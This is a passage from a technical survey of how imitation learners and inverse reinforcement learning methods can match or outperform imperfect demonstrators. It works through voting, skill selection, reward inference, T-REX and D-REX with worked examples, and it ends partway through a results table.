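Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent experts are each right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no cases, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With 101 such experts, it is right about 2% of the time. A vote finds the right answer only if more experts choose it than any particular wrong one. With two options, more than half the experts must be right. With many options, a small minority is enough as long as the others disagree among themselves.

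The same procedure discards rare good answers along with rare mistakes. If one commuter in twenty knows the 20-minute road, a copier that follows the most common choice will still take the 30-minute one. It will also keep any bad habit that most commuters share, because voting counts people's choices without modeling their errors.

### Learning from specialists

A vote treats all the experts alike, but people tend to write more about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend the theory, adding two routes to transcendence besides the removal of scattered mistakes, which it calls *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the learner draws on whichever experts know a topic best. In *skill generalisation*, it combines knowledge from several experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

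Selection can work even when the learner samples. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If they contribute equally to the training data on both topics, a learner that samples also scores 60%, as Proposition 1 requires. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, the learner's score on each topic is

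$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

The learner beats both experts without taking a vote. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(a)$ be the reward that expert $a$ earns on average for input $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ be the share of the training data on $x$ that comes from $a$. A learner that reproduces the mixture can outperform both experts only if, averaged over the test inputs,

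$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(a) - r_x(b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

The condition requires that whoever is better on a topic also tends to supply more of the data on it. In the example above, the left side is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for both topics. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer knew more about both subjects and wrote most of the text on both, the left side would still be positive, but any contribution from the cryptographer would make the learner worse than the lawyer.

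To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world of about 25,000 entities with 54,500 facts connecting them. They borrowed its structure from a real database but gave every entity a fictional name, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each simulated expert received its own version of this world, in which some facts were correct and others had one entity replaced by another of the same type, such as one country by another. The researchers used simple templates to turn each version into short paragraphs, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on those paragraphs.

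In the denoising test, every expert wrote about everything and made independent mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as an individual expert. At low temperature, the model favors the most common answer. That can be the correct one even when only 20 of the 100 experts know it, because the other 80 spread their errors over many different wrong answers.

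For the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made each expert more accurate in some than in others. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely the experts stuck to what they knew. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who was right about 30% of an area had a 30% chance of writing down each fact in it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, even an expert who knew nothing about an area wrote down a fifth of its facts, all wrong. The model became more accurate as $\alpha$ rose, and with enough experts it became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

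Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, which a vote can't fix. But in this test, too, their simulated experts made independent random errors. The test shows that the model benefits when experts keep to their own fields, but not how well selection works when all the non-experts believe the same wrong thing.

### Answers that no expert knew

To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues asked two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One expert knew who wrote the film, and another knew which award that person had won, but no expert knew both. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the form of the question, they added 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both halves.

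The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%. The score passed 60% when the model was allowed to name the screenwriter before giving the award. Writing down the intermediate step splits a question nobody could answer into two that somebody could, so the harder task becomes a case of selection.

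The paper includes an argument for why a learner might combine facts. Memorising two-step answers takes one entry per answer, while chaining single facts takes one entry per fact plus a fixed overhead for the chaining. Once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than this overhead, chaining is the simpler solution, and a learner biased toward simple solutions will find it. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and at most 54,500 single facts, so unless the overhead is very large, such a learner should have answered nearly everything. The score of 34% suggests that real networks have only a weak bias toward simple solutions.

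Of the three ways, only combining knowledge could lead a copier to a route no commuter has driven from end to end. If one neighbour knows a fast way across the river and another knows a fast way from the bridge to the office, a learner might join the two, but it can't complete the route this way if nobody has driven an essential stretch. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues say that removing noise is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

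### Predicting people and being one

All these results concern how well a learner performs once it can predict its teachers. The AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2023) considers how much ability that prediction takes. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting all the text on the internet is not a task whose difficulty "caps out" at the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists the products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply. A program that predicts the page from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a predictor has to work out what they found. People may also spend hours on a passage that a language model has to predict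 in a limited number of computational steps per word.

Yudkowsky argues that an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes, and who reproduces those mistakes on stage, is not necessarily as error-prone as that person.

The examples show that the training task continues to reward improvement beyond human ability, but not that training will produce that improvement. A network can leave the prime factors unpredicted because improving on ordinary sentences is an easier way to reduce its overall error, and no network can predict a truly random slip, however capable it is. Yudkowsky also wrote that the task is "harder than being an actual human", which drew objections. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that being human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since cleverer people do it better. The reviewer accepted the weaker claim that being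 human is not enough to solve the prediction task.

How this affects performance depends on how the text was produced. The page of prime numbers is better than anything its author could have produced by starting from the product, so a learner that copied it perfectly would factor numbers that the author couldn't. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which compares the learner with the recorded answers, all of which are correct in this case. But when the record contains the author's mistakes, a perfect predictor that samples will do no better than the author, however much ability the prediction took.

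Language models were better than people at prediction well before they were better at most tasks. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages from the web. People were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while the language model GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model about a thousand times smaller beat every participant, and people who practised for around five hours did not noticeably improve. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so part of it may reflect people's unfamiliarity with tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues note that researchers at the time still considered language models worse than people at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good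 predictor may still plan badly, and that the models may have won partly by storing more general knowledge than a person can.

Chess again allows a cleaner comparison, because *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design for two purposes, predicting human moves and playing stronger chess, with different training data for each. Despite its name, the design is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on a test where its predecessor, Maia-2, matched 52.0%. Trained on games that the Leela program had played against itself, it added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength and helped Leela defeat Stockfish in tournaments.

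Direct evidence also shows that a predictor can play worse than its internal workings would allow, much like Yudkowsky's actress. Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the move someone at that level would play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They tested whether simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this barely changed with the rating entered, so the network still represented threats when it was predicting players who would miss them.

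Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's final layer, which turns internal activity into a choice of move, separately for each of 71 concepts. On new positions of the same kind, with the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on activity from the highest rating setting, the share was still 80.0%.

Maia-2 did not outperform its teachers, because its training data included games by strong players and the researchers chose positions that it already got right at the highest setting. The retraining also relied on a chess engine to identify the best move in each position, which is information that imitating weak players does not provide.

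## How is a goal inferred from behaviour, and when does pursuing it beat the demonstrator?

A learner that knows the goal can judge its own moves without a chess engine. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the goal from the same recordings that a copier uses. But its standard methods choose a goal by which the demonstrator's behaviour scores as well as possible, so a learner that pursues that goal usually ends up close to the demonstrator. To do better, the learner needs a further assumption about how the demonstrator falls short.

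### What optimal behaviour reveals

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts with a demonstrator whose policy is optimal and fully known, and works out every reward function that fits it. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the demonstrator collects on average from there on. If the policy $\pi$ is optimal, no other action leads to more valuable states on average:

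$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that an optimal policy always takes an action of the highest value. This gives a set of inequalities, because the action the policy takes in each state must have at least as high a value as every alternative. Since the policy is known, each state's value is a fixed weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The inequalities are therefore linear constraints on those rewards, and standard software can search for rewards that satisfy them all.

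The constraints can be very weak. If a driver at a fork always chooses the coast road over the valley road, and the trip ends soon after either one, the only constraint is that the coast road's reward is at least as high as the valley road's. Coast and valley rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 80 and 0, −1 and −100, or 0 and 0, so the driver might love the coast, dislike both roads, or not care.

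Among these, Ng and Russell choose the reward that gives the demonstrator's action the largest advantage over the next-best action, summed over all states. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, this rule assigns 1 to the coast road and −1 to the valley road. It excludes the all-zero reward, but it would assign the same values for a driver who barely preferred the coast.

The assumption of optimality causes more trouble with the commuter, who takes a 30-minute road because they don't know about the 20-minute one. If each minute of travel subtracts one point from the reward, the 30-minute road can be the best choice only if something else about it, such as the scenery, adds at least 10 points. The learner has to conclude that the commuter values the road this much, so it will take the 30-minute road itself.

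### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a demonstrator who really is optimal leaves the reward ambiguous. One source of ambiguity is *reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, and add the following amount to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trip these amounts cancel, except for a term at the start and one at the end. Let $s_0$ be the starting state. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, every policy's return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best. For example, if $\gamma = 1$ and the commuter gains a point for every kilometre closer to the office and loses one for every kilometre farther away, every route earns the same total from these points, the distance from home to the office. Nobody could therefore tell from the commuter's driving whether the points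 were part of the goal.

The extra points do no harm while they reflect real distance. But a learner might attach them to particular turns, such as four points for turning left at the church because that road leads four kilometres closer to the office. If roadworks later divert that road back towards home, the learner will still count four points for taking it.

A reward can also identify the best option without ranking the others. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove this with a three-action example in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. As an analogy, suppose a driver always crosses a river by the bridge, though there is also a slow ferry and a dangerous ford. A reward of 1 for the bridge and 0 for the other two explains this behaviour perfectly. If the bridge closes, a learner with this reward has no reason to prefer the ferry to the ford.

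Watching the demonstrator in other circumstances can narrow down the possible rewards. For example, observing the driver on a few mornings when the bridge is closed would show how the driver values the ferry. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if a demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always, a learner can recover its reward, up to an added constant, by observing its behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Offline Inverse RL* instead develops ways to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour, without choosing one.

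### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without resolving the ambiguity. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the car's lane and whether it has hit anything. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ lists their weights, then

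$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s), \qquad J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The list $\mu(\pi)$ gives the expected total of each feature under the policy $\pi$. Two policies with the same totals earn the same return, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the commuter's average of 36 minutes and one loaf of bread therefore matches the return of $-36 + b$, without knowing the bread's value $b$.

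Their algorithm reaches this match step by step:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The learner can then mix the policies it has found, picking one at random before each trip, so that its average totals come close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the process ends after a limited number of rounds, but they stress that the weights it finds may not be the demonstrator's.

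On a simulated 128-by-128 grid, this method approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simple copiers needed. One of those copiers moved at random whenever it reached an unfamiliar square, so it was a weak baseline. The goal-inferring learner also had an exact model of how moves worked on the grid.

Abbeel and Ng drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first, and in the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced every style. After observing the nice style, it almost never hit anything. After observing the nasty style, it was colliding about 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the teacher, and it inferred a positive reward for collisions.

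### Better routes are exponentially more likely

Matching totals still leaves a choice, because many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that is as spread out as the match allows, so that the model favours no path without evidence. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path the probability

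$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\,\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}$$

Here $f(\text{path})$ is the list of feature totals along the path, $\theta$ is the list of reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

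To fit the weights, the learner compares the feature totals in the recordings with those its model predicts. It raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator collects more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match.

This example leaves out the bakery and uses driving time as the only feature. The commuter takes 30 minutes on nine mornings in ten and 40 minutes on the tenth. If each minute lowers the reward by $c$ points, the model makes the shorter drive $e^{10c}$ times as likely as the longer one. The commuter takes the shorter drive 9 times as often, so $c = \ln(9)/10$, or about 0.22 points per minute. A learner that follows the model's probabilities will average 31 minutes, like the commuter. A learner that instead looks for the best route under this reward will take 30 minutes, or 20 if it has a map.

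This worked because the calculation left out the 20-minute road. If the model includes that road, the inferred reward has to fit a commuter who could drive for 20, 30 or 40 minutes and averages 31. Choosing at random would give an average of 30, so the best fit is a reward of about 0.015 points for each extra minute, as if the commuter slightly enjoyed driving. A learner that pursued this goal would take the wrong turn every morning. The same recordings can therefore produce a learner that drives better or worse than the commuter, depending on which routes it assumes the commuter knew about.

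Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. To save computing time, the researchers considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes for each trip. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72% for a model that predicted the route with the shortest expected time.

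These scores measure how well the model predicts taxi drivers' routes, not whether it chooses better ones. Drivers who left the expected fastest route might have known about something the map omitted, or might have been wrong.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later version, maximum causal entropy, as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning as of 2022. In this version, the demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, which includes the rewards expected later.

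### Why the demonstrator's faults survive

Abbeel and Ng (2004) guarantee that the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that it will therefore also do "almost as badly", because matching a demonstrator's poor feature totals gives poor results.

Adversarial imitation has the same target. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, one network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The learner earns reward for behaviour that this network classifies as the demonstrator's, and training aims to make the two indistinguishable to the network. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's method in similar terms, with the inferred "reward function" acting as a classifier that separates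 the expert from the learner.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace maximum causal entropy and GAIL to one underlying problem:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\Big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_D) + \beta H(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy, $J_r$ is the return under a candidate reward $r$, and $\beta H(\pi)$ is a bonus for acting unpredictably. For each candidate reward, the inner step finds the policy that beats the demonstrator by the largest margin, counting the bonus. The outer step then selects the reward with the smallest such margin, so the inferred goal is the one on which the demonstrator appears to have the least room to improve.

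Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with unlimited data, this is equivalent to an ordinary form of copying. The method selects, from the policies that the candidate rewards could produce, the one that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. They also show that a sufficiently flexible reward can encode a copy. If a copier gives action $a$ the probability $p(a \mid s)$, then the reward $r(s,a) = \beta \log p(a \mid s)$ makes a learner with the same bonus for unpredictability reproduce the copier exactly. Such a reward contains no more information about the goal than the copier did.

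In practice the match is imperfect, and the learner can do worse or better than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues ran GAIL on nine simulated robot and video-game tasks, with partly trained programs as the demonstrators. It scored below the average demonstration on six of them and beat the best demonstration on only one, a hopping-robot task, where it scored about 2,700 compared with 1,168.

### Knowing which features are good

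Syed and Schapire's way past this limit is to tell the learner which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each one matters. They treat learning as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the least favourable weights. With every feature defined so that more is better, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\; w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_D)\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

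The opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the demonstrator, so $v^*$ is the largest lead the learner can hold on every feature at once. If the demonstrator scores 6 for speed and 4 for safety, and the learner scores 7 and 6, the learner is ahead by at least one point whatever the weights are.

The value $v^*$ is never negative. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the learner could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. By the minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the value of the game. With enough data and computation, the learner's return is at least the demonstrator's plus $v^*$, minus a small error.

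The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the demonstrator, finds the best policy for the new weights, and repeats. The final learner picks one of the resulting policies at random at the start of each trip.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator and specified that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One demonstrator drove at top speed, ignored other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second, while the learner drove equally fast and had 0.5. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second, while the learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both demonstrators' speeds and collision rates.

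Syed and Schapire also ran their algorithm without a demonstrator, and it again produced a car that drove at medium speed and hit nothing. The teacher therefore seems to have contributed nothing in the second test, and the improvement came from what the engineers had said about the features.

That information could also be wrong. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver was aiming for collisions, and a learner that assumed collisions were bad would have misunderstood the driver's goal. If designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its opposite. But no policy can increase both, so $v^*$ falls to zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

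### The flight the pilot meant to fly

A demonstrator's mistakes can also reveal the goal if they differ from one attempt to the next. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, used this to teach aerobatics to a remote-controlled helicopter. They assumed that their expert pilot was trying to fly the same ideal path each time and kept missing it in different ways:

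$$y^{k}_{j} = z_{\tau(k,j)} + \delta^{k}_{j} + \text{noise}$$

Here $y^k_j$ is the helicopter's recorded state and controls at moment $j$ of flight $k$, and $z$ is the path the pilot intended. The index $\tau(k,j)$ gives the matching moment on that path, since the pilot may fly a section faster on one attempt than on another. The term $\delta^k_j$ is slow, unintended drift.

The algorithm stretches or compresses each flight in time to fit its current estimate of the intended path, then improves that estimate using the aligned flights and a model of how the helicopter moves, and repeats both steps. Without the alignment, a simple average of the flights would combine different moments of the manoeuvre and produce a path that no helicopter could fly. The aligned flights also show where the model's predictions are wrong, so the researchers could correct the model for each part of the manoeuvre.

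They also gave the algorithm some advice, such as that a helicopter doing flips should stay in one place. This helped with errors that the pilot made on every flight. The inferred loops were also rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, even though they had not specified that loops should be round.

The helicopter performed the first autonomous loops and "tic-tocs", in which it swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail pointing at the ground. Coates and colleagues had repeatedly failed to fly a tic-toc from a path they designed by hand, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt. On rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the best earlier controller, which followed a hand-designed path. They report that their helicopter flew as well as the pilot and often better, but they support this with plots of the flight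 paths and give no numerical score for the pilot.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), the pilot usually flew each manoeuvre about ten times and the researchers kept the five or so best flights, so the algorithm relied on people to judge which attempts came close to the goal. It also inferred a path, which is much more specific than a reward function. The final controller was rewarded for staying close to that path, so it could fly the pilot's loop more accurately but could not discover a different manoeuvre that the pilot would have liked more.

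### How bad does the demonstrator have to be?

Brown and colleagues give a general condition under which pursuing an inferred reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. Let $R^*$ be the true reward and $\hat R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ the inferred one, with weights whose absolute values add up to no more than one. Let $\epsilon(s) = R^*(s) - \hat R(s)$ be the error in each state. Their Theorem 1 says that the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ earns a higher true return than the average demonstration if

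$$\underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations})}_{\text{suboptimality gap}} \;>\; \underbrace{\|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty}_{\text{shortfall in feature totals}} \;+\; \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, and all returns use the true reward. The shortfall is the largest difference between the two policies in any single feature total, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error in any state.

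The right-hand side limits how far the learner can fall below the best possible return. Differences in feature totals can reduce its return by no more than the first term. The factor of 2 is there because, in each state, the inferred reward may be too low for the best policy and too high for the learner's. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up these errors over all future steps. If the demonstrator is farther below the best return than this limit, the learner must outperform it.

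Suppose the shortfall in feature totals is 0.5 and the largest reward error is 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator must score more than $0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5$ points below the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to $0.5 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.5$. A demonstrator who scores 3 points below the best policy meets the condition in the first case but not in the second. To restore the guarantee in the second case, the learner would have to reduce its largest reward error to below 0.0125, a quarter of its current size.

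A longer horizon matters less when the demonstrator makes mistakes all the time. A demonstrator who loses 0.2 points at every step loses 2 points in total when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the condition holds in both cases.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An inferred reward that is 5 points too low in every state still ranks all policies correctly, so optimising it gives the best possible policy. Yet with $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem applies only if the demonstrator is at least 100 points below the best policy. The first term can be dropped, leaving only the error term, if the learner finds the best policy for its inferred reward, because $\pi^*$ then can't score higher than $\hat\pi$ on that reward.

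Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward, so it is better at explaining success than predicting it. A worse demonstrator leaves more room for improvement but also tends to provide worse evidence about the goal. If the learner wrongly concludes that the commuter prefers the 30-minute road, the commuter's large gap doesn't help, because the same mistake creates a large reward error. Brown and colleagues therefore focus on reducing that error, using rankings of better and worse demonstrations.

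### New surroundings and more capable bodies

An inferred reward can be useful even when the learner would not beat the demonstrator at the original task. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), another agent with the same goals and surroundings can use the reward unchanged, and an agent whose goals and surroundings differ slightly can use it as a starting point. Ge's slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which cover Abbeel and Ng's work, give examples of robots that learned a reward in one car park or on one kind of terrain and then used it in a different car park or on different terrain.

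The learner may also have abilities that the demonstrator lacked. Brown and colleagues note that their theorem compares only feature totals and reward errors, so the learner and the demonstrator don't need the same actions or physics. If the commuter's goal is to reach the office quickly, a courier on a motorcycle can pursue it by riding between lanes of stationary traffic. A courier who only imitated the commuter wouldn't ride there, because no car ever drove between the lanes.

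Transfer depends more on getting the reward right. The learner that assigned a reward of 1 to the bridge and 0 to everything else behaved perfectly while the bridge was open. The motorcycle courier faces a similar problem, because a commuter in a car never had to show how much speed they would give up to avoid being hit by a lorry.

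## What extra information helps a learner see past poor demonstrations?

The learner that valued only the bridge could not choose between the ferry and the ford. Telling it that a ferry crossing went better than a ford crossing would have helped. Such comparisons can also help a learner do better than every demonstration. Suppose the commuter ranks three recorded drives of 30, 35 and 40 minutes from best to worst. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that justifies all three drives, so it will conclude that time matters little. A learner that has to explain the ranking will conclude that shorter drives are better. With a map, it will then choose the 20-minute road, which none of the recordings show.

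The learner can use a ranking to learn only about things that differ between the demonstrations. Every recorded morning includes the bakery, so no ranking of those mornings can show whether the stop is worth five minutes. Coincidences can also mislead the learner. If it rained during the slow drives, the learner may infer that the commuter dislikes rain.

### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. A neural network gives each state a score, and a recording's total, $S(\tau)$, is the sum of its states' scores. For every pair in which recording $\tau_j$ ranks above recording $\tau_i$, training reduces the loss

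$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,S(\tau_i) - S(\tau_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct order. If the better recording's total is 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50% and the pair adds 0.69. If the better recording's total is 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere gives every pair equal totals, so it can't predict which recording is better, and training moves away from it.

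A dozen recordings are too few to train a network, so T-REX cuts them into short clips and gives each clip the rank of its recording. Some clips are mislabeled as a result, because a poor recording can contain a good stretch. For most games, the researchers also made sure when pairing clips that the one from the better recording started no earlier than the one from the worse recording. This encouraged the network to give higher scores to later stages of a game. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well on the learned reward. T-REX requires only the states in the demonstrations, not the demonstrator's actions.

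Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they recorded 12 demonstrations by a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, which involves finding a way through mazes while pursuing several objectives, T-REX scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

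In the worst set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the robot crawled, and the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX learned from the ranking that faster crawling was better, and it covered 46.9 by crawling faster, but it did not find a different way to move. A program trained on the true reward covered 199.

In another test, T-REX learned from novice human players' recordings of five games, again ranked by score. It beat the best human recording in three of them, including Video Pinball (20,000 compared with 4,210), but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. In a separate test, crowd workers watched pairs of the program's recordings and chose the better one. The majority choice matched the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but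 it scored almost nothing in Enduro, the racing game where the workers' choices were least accurate.

### How fast comparisons narrow down the goal

In their work on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a learner needs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, and let $\mu(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a recording. If $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$, then

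$$w \cdot \big(\mu(\tau_j) - \mu(\tau_i)\big) > 0$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights, a region called a half-space. A random correct comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so the ambiguity shrinks exponentially. To remove $x$ per cent of it takes

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

comparisons. For 99% this gives 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough, and ten remove 99.9%.

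The proof assumes that nearly all the candidate rewards are wrong, and that the comparisons are a random sample of all possible comparisons and eliminate the candidates evenly. A real ranking is less informative than such a sample because many of its comparisons are redundant. Twelve ranked recordings form 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. The wrong rewards that remain may also have an important error, such as the wrong value for the bread when every recorded drive stops at the bakery.

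### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking demonstrations takes a person's time, and old recordings may come without any ranking. Brown and colleagues' second algorithm, D-REX, makes its own ranking by deliberately spoiling a copy of the demonstrator:

1. Train a copier on the unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copier many times at several noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual action otherwise.
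3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well on that reward.

D-REX learns what gets worse as noise in the copier's actions increases, then looks for behaviour that improves it. It assumes that the copier is much better than random and that more noise makes it worse. If the copier chooses the best action with probability $q$ and there are many possible actions, adding noise $\epsilon$ makes it choose a worse one with probability $1 - q(1-\epsilon)$. For $q = 0.6$, that is 40% without noise, 70% at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 100% when every action is random. The formula assumes $q$ is the same in every state. In tests, the copiers' scores fell fairly steadily towards the random level as noise increased.

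Noise disrupts everything a demonstrator does consistently, including bad habits. Random turns would make the commuter late for work, but would also make them miss the bakery. D-REX would therefore tend to treat buying bread as part of the goal, even if the commuter would be glad to stop.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on the same nine tasks as the adversarial copier GAIL, two with simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs, which supplied one 1,000-step recording for each robot and ten recordings for each game. The D-REX scores below are averages for the best of three training runs. Choosing the best run required the true score, which the learner never saw.

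| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Copier | Reward of 1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | not tested | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | not tested | 972.9 |
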